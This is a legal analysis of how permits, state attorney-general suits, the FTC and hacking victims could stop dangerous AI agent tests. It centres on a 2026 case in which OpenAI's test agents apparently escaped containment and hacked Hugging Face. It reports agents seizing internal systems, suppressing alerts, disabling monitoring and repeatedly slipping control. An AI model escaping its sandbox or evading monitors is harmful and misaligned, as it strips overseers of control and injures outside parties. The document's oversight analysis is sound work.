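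The order was also limited to public roads, and the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) explains that Cruise could continue testing with a safety driver. The suspension had no end date, and to have it lifted, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies. Requesting a hearing would not pause it. Police could impound any car that Cruise ran in violation of the order, but there is no ready equivalent for software.

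Cruise went further than California required and halted its driverless service across the country. It later resumed testing in Arizona, and California's utilities commission fined it $112,500 over allegations of a cover-up, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. The company also admitted giving federal safety investigators a false record and agreed to pay $500,000, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

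The suspension came 22 days after the crash, which is far too slow for the escape case. For the first 11 days, the DMV did not have the full video. The remaining delay is harder to excuse, because the DMV had the footage and could order a suspension that took effect immediately.

### Rocket launches and mishap investigations

A company needs a license or permit to launch a rocket from the United States. Under the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on launches, operations, and reentries*, American companies generally need one to launch from abroad too, so they cannot avoid the rules by launching overseas. The FAA administers the system for the Transportation Secretary. The U.S. Code allows the government to suspend a license or stop a launch immediately to protect public safety, property, national security or foreign policy, and the order stays in force during review. Licensees must also admit federal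 observers, including at sites where a contractor assembles the rocket. With similar access to an AI lab, an official could check the logs on site without waiting for the lab to send them.

After something goes wrong, the FAA usually relies on its mishap rules. Its *Compliance, Enforcement & Mishap* lists nine kinds of event that count as mishaps, including a failure to complete a launch as planned, even if nobody is hurt. The company must preserve its data and file a preliminary written report within five days. It then normally investigates itself, under a plan the FAA has approved and with the FAA watching. It may fly that type of vehicle again once the FAA has accepted its final report and the company has carried out the corrections, or earlier if the FAA agrees that another flight would not put the public at unacceptable risk.

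SpaceX launched the twelfth test flight of Starship, the very large rocket it is developing, on May 22, 2026. The upper stage reached the Indian Ocean as intended, but the booster failed to slow down and exploded when it hit the Gulf of Mexico. There were no reports of injuries or damage to public property. Five days later the FAA classified the failure as a mishap and barred the next launch until SpaceX had investigated, according to Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026). The causes included heat damage during stage separation and wrong settings in an engine alarm system. SpaceX identified four corrective actions, and the FAA closed the review on July 13, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX's next test flight* (2026).

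Hugging Face shut OpenAI's agents out of its servers that same Monday. OpenAI had resumed its cyber tests six days earlier without asking anyone for permission. SpaceX had waited 47 days for permission to repeat a test that had injured no one, although it would have needed some of that time anyway to fix the booster.

The wait did not stop the rocket program from advancing. Starship reached orbit for the first time on September 28, on its fourteenth flight, according to David (2026), in *SpaceX Report*. Launch failures are common. *Commercial Space Transportation* (2023), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, counts 50 mishaps in 433 launches from 2000 to early 2023, none of which killed or seriously injured a member of the public. This is partly because rockets mostly fail over empty water, whereas an agent that reaches the internet is immediately connected to other people's computers.

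### Arguments over a permit for AI tests

The simplest objection to copying these systems is delay. The FDA has 30 days to consider a proposed trial, and the government has up to 180 to decide on a launch license. AI labs run thousands of tests, and if each one needed its own approval, they would learn much less about what their models can do. Complex permitting also slows launches and favors established companies, according to a White House order on commercial spaceflight quoted in Astronomy's *Commercial spaceflight receives boost with Trump order*. The paperwork could similarly burden a small AI developer more than it would OpenAI.

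A permit can cover more than one run, however. California's permits let a company test driverless cars without approval for each trip, and one drug application can cover several trials. The pathogen rules combine general registration of the laboratory with separate approval for a few especially risky experiments, such as deliberately making certain pathogens resistant to drugs. An AI law could likewise require a lab to register its test environment and get separate approval only for especially risky tests, such as running a new model with its safeguards off and a possible route to the internet. Most of the delay would then come when the lab first registered or when it changed its containment.

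Lack of expertise is a more serious problem. *FAA's launch mishap investigations need a rethink, government report finds*, an article on Space.com, reports the GAO's finding that in practice the FAA leaves mishap investigations to the companies. The FAA estimated that doing the work itself could take 10 to 20 times as long, Payload reported. Starship's seventh and eighth flights both exploded. In early 2025 the FAA verified that SpaceX would carry out eleven corrections after the seventh, according to Flying's *FAA Concludes Blue Origin, Space X January 'Mishap' Investigations*. An AI regulator would probably depend on the labs even more than the FAA depends on launch companies, at least at first, and its approval could be worth little.

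Defenders of permits can answer that a regulator needs less expertise to judge an explanation than to produce one. The developer has to explain the failure and propose the remedy, and officials can refuse permission if the explanation has gaps. This is true, but the process works badly when the developer is mistaken, or when it omits something officials do not know to ask for, as Cruise did. A right to inspect, like the one regulators have over rocket launches, would help with omissions but not with honest mistakes.

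The third objection is political misuse. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that an "FDA for AI" would lead to legal uncertainty and capture by the industry, and that officials would probably use it to punish companies they disliked. He thinks the risk of retaliation is especially high for AI because people use it to create expressive content. He is mainly concerned with approval before release, but requiring permits for tests would give officials the same opportunity earlier. Complaints about this sort of discretion are old. When the FDA wrote its rules in 1987, several commenters objected to the proposed grounds and procedures for clinical holds (FDA, *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*).

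Londoño himself considers the government's informal handling of AI models in June 2026 worse in some ways than a formal permit system, because nobody knew the standard, the government published no reasons and Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get its models back. Although he objects to an FDA-style process, he accepts that it at least ties decisions to specific technical risks and lets companies contest those decisions. He wants Congress to write a limited regime with clear standards. Developers may therefore face political pressure even without a permit system, and they would then face it without published rules.

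A permit would be useful after a warning because the agency could stop a test when the developer has supplied too little information. That power is also the easiest to abuse, since an official can always ask for more. Letting the test resume after a deadline unless the agency has given written reasons would limit the abuse. The FDA has a roughly similar rule for new trials but not for trials on hold. Because a halt to agent testing may rest on one employee's report, it would be sensible to set a deadline for both new and halted tests.

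### If AI tests needed a permit

Suppose that Congress required a permit for hazardous agent tests, with a hold modeled on the FDA's and mishap reports modeled on the FAA's. (Some pending bills would license AI in other ways.)

In the escape case, the company that finds the agents calls the regulator on Friday evening. The official on duty calls the lab, which refuses to stop the test or explain itself, so the official imposes a hold by telephone, making the test unlawful from then on. The company's records of the intrusion are enough evidence, because the official only has to conclude that containment has failed or that the lab has not shown otherwise. The order could be in place before midnight if someone with the authority to issue it is working that night. Legal power alone would not guarantee such a quick response, since the DMV had that power and still took 11 days.

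A lab that has refused the victim might refuse the regulator too, and somebody would then have to go to court. As with a closed mine, the judge would mostly have to decide whether the lab had disobeyed. The lab would also risk its permits for every other test, which is probably the stronger pressure to comply. The hold should still allow some activity, such as running the model on a sealed network to find out what went wrong, as Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver.

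The permit makes more difference in the warning case. After the employee makes her report, the regulator asks the lab for the logs. If the lab does not produce them, or if they do not show that containment is working, the regulator can impose a hold even though nobody has been harmed. The lab then has a reason to disclose the evidence quickly, because the test stays stopped until it does.

If the FAA's approach had applied to OpenAI and the alert of June 27 had counted as a mishap, the company would have had to file a written report by July 2, nine days before the break-in at Hugging Face. A regulator would probably not have seen more in that alert than OpenAI's on-call staff did. The outage of July 4, when agents took over an internal service, was much harder to dismiss. After it, OpenAI would have needed the regulator's agreement to resume the tests. The regulator might have accepted the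 repairs, as the FAA accepted SpaceX's before the eighth flight, but OpenAI would first have had to explain how the agents took control.

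## Injunctions sought by state attorneys general

A state attorney general can sue AI developers, who need no permit that a state could suspend. Of the powers that might stop an agent test, this is the one officials are trying to use. In the autumn of 2026, the attorneys general of Florida and California each asked a judge to restrain OpenAI, partly or wholly because its agents had broken into other people's computers.

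### Unfair competition and public nuisance

Like the federal government, the states forbid companies from treating the public unfairly or deceptively. California's Unfair Competition Law, which begins at section 17200 of its Business and Professions Code, prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". An attorney general needs to prove only one of these. A practice is unlawful if it violates another law, such as the state's ban on breaking into computers. It is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if nobody can show a loss. Unfairness is the vaguest of the three, and judges often decide it by weighing a practice's harm against its usefulness. A judge who finds a violation can order the company to stop and impose a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation.

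Under California's Civil Code, public nuisance covers anything that injures health or obstructs the use of property, if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. The state's Supreme Court also requires the interference to be substantial and unreasonable. Section 3494 lets authorized public officials abate, or end, a public nuisance. In one respect, this law suits an internal experiment better than consumer protection law does, because a nuisance need not involve a customer, a sale or a false statement.

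Under both laws, the attorney general requests an injunction and a judge decides whether to grant it. A cease-and-desist letter is therefore not binding. It warns that the sender may sue, and ignoring it is not a further offense, though conduct that was already illegal remains illegal. By contrast, some agencies can issue cease-and-desist orders, which statutes require companies to obey.

A letter can still have legal effects. If it leads a company to expect a lawsuit, the company has to keep the relevant evidence, and a judge may penalize it for destroying any. The letter also makes it harder for the company to claim later that it did not know about the danger.

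### The letter, Alabama's subpoena and Florida's request

On August 3, 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen other attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked the company to "immediately cease and desist" from internal evaluations that prompt its models to pursue "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", a phrase they took from OpenAI's account of the July test. They said OpenAI could resume such tests once it showed it could run them "in a controlled and responsible way". They did not specify what evidence would be enough or who would judge it.

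This wording covers every test like ExploitGym, even one on a perfectly sealed network, but not training runs or agents doing ordinary work inside the company. OpenAI has since had trouble with its internal agents, reporting in October that they could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

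The attorneys general only "ask" for the halt, but they "demand" that OpenAI protect employees who report unlawful or harmful activities. They also list eleven kinds of records to preserve, including any concerns staff had raised about safeguards in testing. The only state laws they mention are those on consumer protection and data privacy, which they say OpenAI "may have violated".

Three weeks later, Alabama took a step with more legal force. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena for documents to find out whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. A subpoena can produce evidence for a lawsuit, but it does not stop a test. If a company resists, the state usually has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena.

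Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman in a state court in Highlands County on June 1, before the break-in at Hugging Face. The complaint ran to more than 80 pages and made ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Those claims were about ChatGPT and its users. But when Attorney General James Uthmeier requested a temporary injunction in that case on September 28, he cited agents that had hacked into outside servers and government websites, as Sutton (2026) reported in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*.

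Journalists described the request differently. Sutton wrote that Uthmeier wanted to restrict how OpenAI operates ChatGPT in Florida. Stan (2026) wrote in *Stop calling it safe* that Uthmeier wanted the court to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. Kveglis (2026) described the request in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* as a temporary stop until more safety measures were in place.

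A Florida judge clearly has authority over a service that OpenAI sells to Floridians, but the judge's authority over how a company in San Francisco develops its models is much less clear. OpenAI could argue that the Constitution limits how far one state may regulate conduct in another, and that its tests have too little to do with Florida for a court there to hear the claim. California courts would not ordinarily have to enforce another state's temporary order. As of early December 2026, the Florida court does not appear to have ruled.

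### California's complaint

California has no such difficulty, because OpenAI has its headquarters there. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. He had signed a memorandum with OpenAI when it restructured in 2025. Bonta is a Democrat and the fifteen attorneys general who wrote the August letter are Republicans, so OpenAI faces pressure from both parties.

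Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. He rejects the rogue AI explanation and calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". He argues that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively but removed their safeguards anyway. He says the company assured the public that it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

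Bonta also describes other incidents in which OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized access to or attacked code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases of health records, and got administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself. He alleges that the company recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number does not show how serious the incidents were, and Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

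Some of this may change after OpenAI answers in court. For example, Bonta writes that OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it, but OpenAI wrote in its published account that it discovered its own role during an internal investigation.

The complaint makes two legal claims, unfair competition under section 17200 and public nuisance under section 3494. It seeks an injunction, abatement of the nuisance, the surrender of profits from the unlawful conduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 against each of two defendants for each violation, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The state could get much more by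 counting the people whom OpenAI misled, but the injunction is the most important remedy for changing the tests.

Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, describes the injunction sought as an order to cease "such risky activities with its models". Boone describes it as an order requiring OpenAI to change its business practices. Neither identifies a specific test, model or missing safeguard. Bonta objects to testing without adequate protection, so his theory fits conditions on testing better than a total ban. At his press conference, he compared models to cars and toys, which companies may build and test if they take proper precautions.

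So far, the complaint only obliges OpenAI to answer it. Courts normally grant the kind of injunction it seeks at the end of a case, and an attorney general who wants one sooner has to file a separate motion. Bonta does not appear to have filed one by early December, and no ruling or hearing date had been reported. On November 22 he was still explaining the suit in his newsletter, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

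OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that Bonta appeared to be singling out the company for a challenge that every major lab has identified. He told Boone that since July OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions. He also said that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta contradicts that last claim in the complaint, where he writes that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Other labs do have the same problem, but that is not much of a defense, and it could even help Bonta argue that the danger is foreseeable.

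Four advocacy groups had sued in the same court under the same statute on November 12. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names five AI companies, and the groups want all five to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Unlike Bonta, the groups have to show that they lost money or property themselves.

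### The argument for an injunction, and the objections

An argument for stopping or restricting the tests under these laws would go roughly like this:

1. Internal testing is a business practice.
2. OpenAI's tests misled or endangered the public.
3. Without an order, the harm will probably recur.
4. A court can define what it forbids and supervise whether OpenAI obeys.
5. Therefore, the court should issue an injunction.

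OpenAI would have a weak objection to premise 1 in California if it argued that section 17200 is about how companies sell and compete, and that OpenAI never planned to sell the July prototype. In 2020 the state used the same law against Uber and Lyft for treating their drivers as independent contractors, even though that was a matter between the companies and their workers. OpenAI's own reason for testing without safeguards also connects the tests to its products.

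The objection is stronger in Florida, where the consumer law applies to "trade or commerce", defined as advertising, offering, providing or distributing something. An unreleased model hardly fits that definition, so Uthmeier may have to rely on his public nuisance claim, which OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* traces to two state statutes and the common law.

Premise 2 combines two different wrongs. The evidence of deception may be good if OpenAI promised secure test environments and robust monitoring and then failed to follow its own policies. OpenAI would probably answer that these were general statements of its aims. Even if Bonta wins this point, the obvious remedy for a misleading statement is an order to stop making it, and OpenAI could obey by correcting its website while it went on testing as before. Bonta would therefore need a further argument to justify an order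 halting the tests.

The remaining ground for an injunction is danger. An attorney general who invokes section 17200 can protect people who are not the company's customers, which helps because those most at risk from an escaped agent may never have used ChatGPT. Against the nuisance claim, OpenAI could argue that its agents harmed a few organizations, each of which can sue for its own losses, rather than the public at large. Barmann notes that Bonta's complaint refers to possible interference with power grids, hospitals and financial institutions. These are fears about a future incident rather than descriptions of what happened in July.

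Courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance law applies. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because a manufacturer does not control its products after selling them. California's courts have applied the law more broadly, holding paint companies liable for promoting lead paint decades earlier, though that case began in 2000 and did not settle until 2019. The Oklahoma court's reasoning about control favors a state that sues over internal testing, because a lab that runs its own agents on its own computers has the control that a manufacturer loses after a sale.

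OpenAI has a reasonable answer to premise 3. An injunction is meant to prevent future harm, and courts refuse one if a company has stopped the conduct and is unlikely to repeat it. OpenAI ended the July runs, shut down the research model and installed new monitoring. But Bonta's evidence is strongest on this premise. OpenAI also made repairs after the July 4 outage, and they did not contain its agents. More than 80 losses of control would be hard to present as one accident, although it matters how many came after the improvements. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint also notes that OpenAI announced on September 25 that it would pause training of its most capable models, then ended the pause on October 1. Because OpenAI could end the pause at its own discretion after six days, the pause gives a court little assurance about the future.

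Premise 4 is the hardest to defend. A judge can punish a company for disobeying an injunction, so the injunction must make clear what the company may not do. An order that said "Do not test unsafely" would be much too vague. The fifteen attorneys general proposed a clearer rule that would prohibit tests that prompt models to pursue advanced exploitation, but it would also prohibit the well-contained tests that show what safeguards must withstand.

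A better order would set conditions. It might forbid OpenAI to run such a test with a working route to the internet, or without a person on duty who can end it. Someone would still have to decide what counts as adequate monitoring. METR has told Congress that many labs rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on instructions in the prompt (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). A judge could appoint an expert to inspect the logs and advise on whether a good AI monitor is enough, as judges have done in other technical cases. OpenAI could object that the court would then be acting as a regulatory agency. California judges may decline to issue an injunction under section 17200 if it would be too burdensome to supervise, or if the dispute involves complicated policy better left to lawmakers or an agency. No agency currently has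 this job, so declining would leave the decision with OpenAI.

An injunction's wording also affects whether it stays in force during an appeal. In California, an appeal usually suspends an order to do something, such as installing a monitor, but not an order to refrain from something. A careful attorney general would therefore ask the judge to prohibit testing without a monitor rather than to order that one be installed. The appeals court could still suspend the prohibition, but OpenAI would have to persuade it to do so.

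### How judges decide on temporary orders

A case like California's can take years, but a judge may restrain the company in the meantime with either of two temporary orders. A temporary restraining order can come within days and lasts until the judge can hold a proper hearing. A preliminary injunction follows such a hearing and can last until trial.

California judges consider both how likely the state is to win at trial and whether the public would suffer more without the order than the company would with it. The stronger the state's case, the less proof of harm it needs, and vice versa. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Inyo*, a 1983 California Supreme Court decision, the state also has an advantage that private plaintiffs lack. If it is enforcing a law that specifically provides for injunctions and shows that it will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the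 harm to the company. The company can rebut this presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, and the judge then compares the actual harms on both sides.

The federal test is stricter. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court required a party seeking a preliminary injunction to show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the order is in the public interest. A mere possibility of irreparable harm is not enough. This test applies to most such requests in federal court, but an attorney general who sues only under state law will normally stay in state court and avoid it.

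*Winter* was itself about whether judges should restrict a hazardous exercise. Environmental groups wanted to limit the Navy's use of sonar in training off Southern California because the noise could injure whales. Lower courts had ordered the Navy to shut the sonar off whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The Supreme Court lifted the restriction because it thought the Navy's need to train under realistic conditions plainly outweighed the harm the groups had shown. A lab would make the same argument for testing models with their safeguards off. It could not expect the deference that judges give the Navy, but a judge would still have to take the argument seriously.

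The lawsuit against Uber and Lyft shows how long a preliminary injunction can take even in a strong case. California and three cities sued on May 5, 2020, in the court where Bonta has now sued OpenAI. The judge granted the injunction on August 10 but delayed it for ten days so that the companies could appeal. The appeals court then suspended the injunction before upholding it in October. In November, voters exempted the companies from the law they were accused of breaking, and the injunction never took effect.

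### Both cases before a judge

Suppose the lab in the escape case is in San Francisco. On Friday night the company that found the agents calls the attorney general's office and sends its logs. State lawyers spend the weekend writing a complaint, taking a sworn statement from one of the company's engineers and preparing a request for a temporary restraining order. If they are slow, San Francisco's city attorney or district attorney can also sue under section 17200.

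The lab's refusal to stop the test makes it easier for state attorneys general to get an injunction. In July OpenAI could say that it did not know what its agents were doing. A lab that keeps the test running after seeing the victim's logs does know, so it is much easier to argue that the lab is breaking the state's computer crime law. The harm is also already happening, so nobody has to predict it. A judge would probably sign a short order to end the run, disconnect its agents and preserve the records.

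California's court rules normally require an applicant to notify the other side by 10 a.m. on the court day before the hearing. If a company finds the agents on a Friday evening, the deadline for a Monday hearing has already passed, so the hearing would ordinarily be on Tuesday. However, a judge can shorten the notice in exceptional circumstances, and California law allows judges to issue injunctions on any day, including Sunday. The state could therefore obtain a halt by Monday if its lawyers work through the weekend and find a judge willing to hear the application.

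A private plaintiff has sought an order on nearly this timetable. Doe's *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026), dated Friday, April 10, asked for a restraining order against OpenAI at a hearing in San Francisco at 11 a.m. the following Monday. She alleged that ChatGPT had fed the delusions of the man stalking her (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*).

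If the judge issues the order without notice to the lab, a hearing must follow within 15 days, or 22 for good cause. Private plaintiffs usually have to post a bond, but the state does not, so a lab that loses an important test to a mistaken order has no bond to claim against. A lab that intentionally disobeyed an injunction under section 17200 would face a civil penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. That is trivial for a frontier developer, so the judge's power to punish contempt, including by jailing the people responsible, is the more serious threat.

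Even so, an order on Monday would have come too late to prevent most of the damage at Hugging Face and would mainly have protected the agents' next targets.

In the warning case, the employee can take her report to the attorney general, but the lab has the logs that would confirm it. The attorney general could subpoena the logs, but a recent example is discouraging. According to Headwaters Wire, California Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 30 and complained on November 16 that the company still had not substantially complied. A test like July's would have ended weeks before then.

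Without the logs, the state could ask for a restraining order based on the employee's sworn statement. But her superiors, who know more about the system than the judge does, think the test can continue. Under the federal test for an injunction, the state would have trouble showing that serious harm is likely. Under California's, it would still have to show a reasonable chance of winning, and it is not clear what law a lab breaks by running a test that has so far stayed contained. Most judges would probably refuse to stop it. A judge might be more willing to order the lab to preserve its records and hand over a few of them quickly, but that could take days or weeks, and the lab could keep running the test in the meantime.

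Her chances would be better if she worked at OpenAI. Bonta already has a case involving the company, so he could file a motion in it instead of starting a new lawsuit. He could also submit her statement with the company's admission that it has lost control of its agents more than 80 times, which might keep a judge from dismissing her worry as one employee's speculation.

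## Injunctions sought by federal agencies and by victims

Like state attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can ask a judge to stop a test. So can a company whose computers a lab's agents have entered. The Justice Department can seek injunctions against some crimes, but not against computer intrusion.

### The FTC's slow and fast procedures

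Federal law forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A deception case is as weak a way to halt a test for the FTC as it is for a state, because the company can correct its statements and go on testing. Unfairness concerns the conduct itself. Under section 45(n) of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, the FTC can call a practice unfair only if it meets three conditions:

1. The practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
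2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The FTC can enforce this rule in its own proceedings, which end in a binding cease-and-desist order if it wins. These proceedings are very slow. In August 2013 the FTC accused LabMD, a medical testing company, of unfairly neglecting the security of patients' data. The commissioners issued their order in July 2016, and a federal appeals court threw it out in June 2018, ruling that it was too vague to enforce. The order required LabMD to maintain a "reasonably designed" security program but did not prohibit any particular practice.

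The FTC can act faster under Section 13(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act. If it has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, it can ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order or a preliminary injunction. The judge considers how likely the FTC is to win and whether the order would serve the public interest. Courts have generally not required the FTC, unlike private plaintiffs, to prove irreparable harm, and the agency does not have to post a bond.

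The wording about present and future violations can defeat a case over past conduct. In 2019 an appeals court in Philadelphia dismissed an FTC case against a drug company because the conduct had ended years earlier and the agency had not shown that it was about to resume. A lab could make the same argument if it ended a run after the first complaint, but not if it refused to stop.

### Whether an unsafe test is unfair to consumers

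*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, lists the FTC's consumer protection powers among the five most promising existing tools for federal oversight of advanced models. Those powers are harder to apply to an internal test, which has no customers.

The first difficulty is showing an injury to consumers, because the agents took code and credentials from a business, Hugging Face, rather than money from the public. But the FTC has long treated small businesses as consumers, and the people who use a hacked service are consumers too, even if they are not the lab's customers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against a company whose website let people create checks without properly verifying that they controlled the bank account. Fraudsters used it to draw on the accounts of strangers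 who had no dealings with Neovi. The court held that Neovi had caused the harm, even though the fraudsters did the stealing. A lab whose own agents do the stealing is in a worse position than Neovi was. The FTC would still have to show that the injury was substantial, which would be easier if the agents had taken personal data or interrupted a service that many people rely on.

The FTC should be able to meet the second condition easily, because users of a website cannot inspect its servers or know that a lab's agents are about to attack it. This is true even if, as a lab might argue, Hugging Face could have secured its servers better.

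A lab would contest the third condition most strongly. It would argue that tests without safeguards benefit consumers by showing what the safeguards on released models must withstand. The FTC would answer that it objects to weak containment, not to testing, and that the only benefit of weak containment is saving time and money. In a 2015 case over three breaches of the hotel company Wyndham's network, an appeals court treated this condition as a cost-benefit analysis that includes the cost of better security. If a judge accepts the FTC's framing, the agency probably wins, and the stronger isolation that labs adopted after July would help show that they could have afforded it earlier. But that framing supports an order to contain the test properly, and a halt only until the lab has done so.

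### Everalbum and Rite Aid

The FTC has already obtained orders that require companies to delete models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company it had accused of misleading users about face recognition and using their photos to develop it. Everalbum had 90 days to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with the photos, and had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

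In December 2023 the FTC settled with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Hundreds of its stores had used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and the FTC said thousands of false matches had led employees to follow, search or accuse innocent people. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and made it delete the photos and any models built from them. Rite Aid must test any similar system it uses afterwards and shut it down if the company cannot control the risks.

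Rite Aid is a better precedent for agent testing than Everalbum because the FTC objected to how Rite Aid ran its system and what it failed to check first. The FTC made Everalbum give up its models because it had built them with photos it should not have used, and nobody has said that OpenAI built its research prototype with data it should not have used. A lab that trained a new model on code its agents had stolen would be closer to Everalbum. Still, the people harmed in the Rite Aid case were the company's own shoppers, and the company had stopped using the system in 2020, so the ban did not halt anything in progress. Both companies also agreed to their orders, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could make an unwilling company delete a model.

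Compliance is hard to verify because a model is a set of files that anyone with access can copy. A sworn statement discourages lying, but it does not reveal a forgotten backup or a smaller model trained to imitate the deleted one. When OpenAI tried to shut down its prototype's whole model family in July, it missed one version for several days. A ban on use is not much easier to check, because an internal test, unlike cameras in a store, leaves most of its traces in the lab's own records. The FTC can demand compliance reports and seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation of an order, but someone has to discover the violation first.

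### The investigation of AI labs

In 2025 the FTC was scaling back its AI enforcement. The Trump administration had told it to review earlier orders that might burden AI innovation, and that December the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could generate fake reviews.

The FTC has been more aggressive in 2026. On September 30 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over dangers to consumers (Associated Press, 2026, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*). The investigation began before the break-in at Hugging Face and also covers METR (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). On October 14 the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. Each was more than 50 pages long and requested documents on security incidents, safeguards,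 marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and it told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

None of this requires a lab to stop anything. As of early December, the FTC does not appear to have sued either company or asked a judge to restrain a test. Its request for marketing materials suggests that it may be preparing a deception case, which would be the less useful kind for stopping a test. Curi reported that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has agreed with other officials that companies should not release unsafe AI systems, but a rule about releases would not have applied to OpenAI's prototype. The investigation still gives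 the FTC leverage, since Anthropic has warned that it could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

### What a victim has to prove

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, is a criminal statute, but section 1030(g) of Title 18 also lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue for compensation and an injunction. The victim usually has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. These include the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring the system, so a company whose engineers spend a weekend on that work could easily reach the threshold.

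Proving the violation is harder. The provisions that fit a break-in like July's require the defendant to have intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or intentionally damaged one. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers, but nobody at OpenAI told them to. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, said he would not consider charges under current law for such incidents (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). A victim who sues faces a lower standard of proof than a prosecutor but has to prove the same intent.

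In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that spread across the early internet and crashed computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the unauthorized access, even though he had not intended the damage. That intent is missing for OpenAI, which meant its agents to attack practice targets in an environment without internet access.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the July incident would read like an indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee." His comparison is a good argument that the law has a gap, but a weaker one that OpenAI broke the law. Courts can attribute an employee's intent to the employer because the employee has an intent that the law recognizes. No court appears to have done the same with a software agent.

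Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could say it did not know this might happen. By that reasoning, later incidents would be at least knowing. Each disclosure strengthens his argument, though knowing that agents sometimes escape is closer to recklessness than to intending them to enter a particular company's servers. A lab could also point out that section 1030(g) excludes claims for negligent software design.

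A victim's cease-and-desist letter cannot compel a lab to stop, but it mostly resolves the intent problem, because it can make it much harder for the lab to call further intrusions accidental. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company kept using automated software to reach Facebook's computers after Facebook had sent it such a letter, and the appeals court held that this later access violated the Act.

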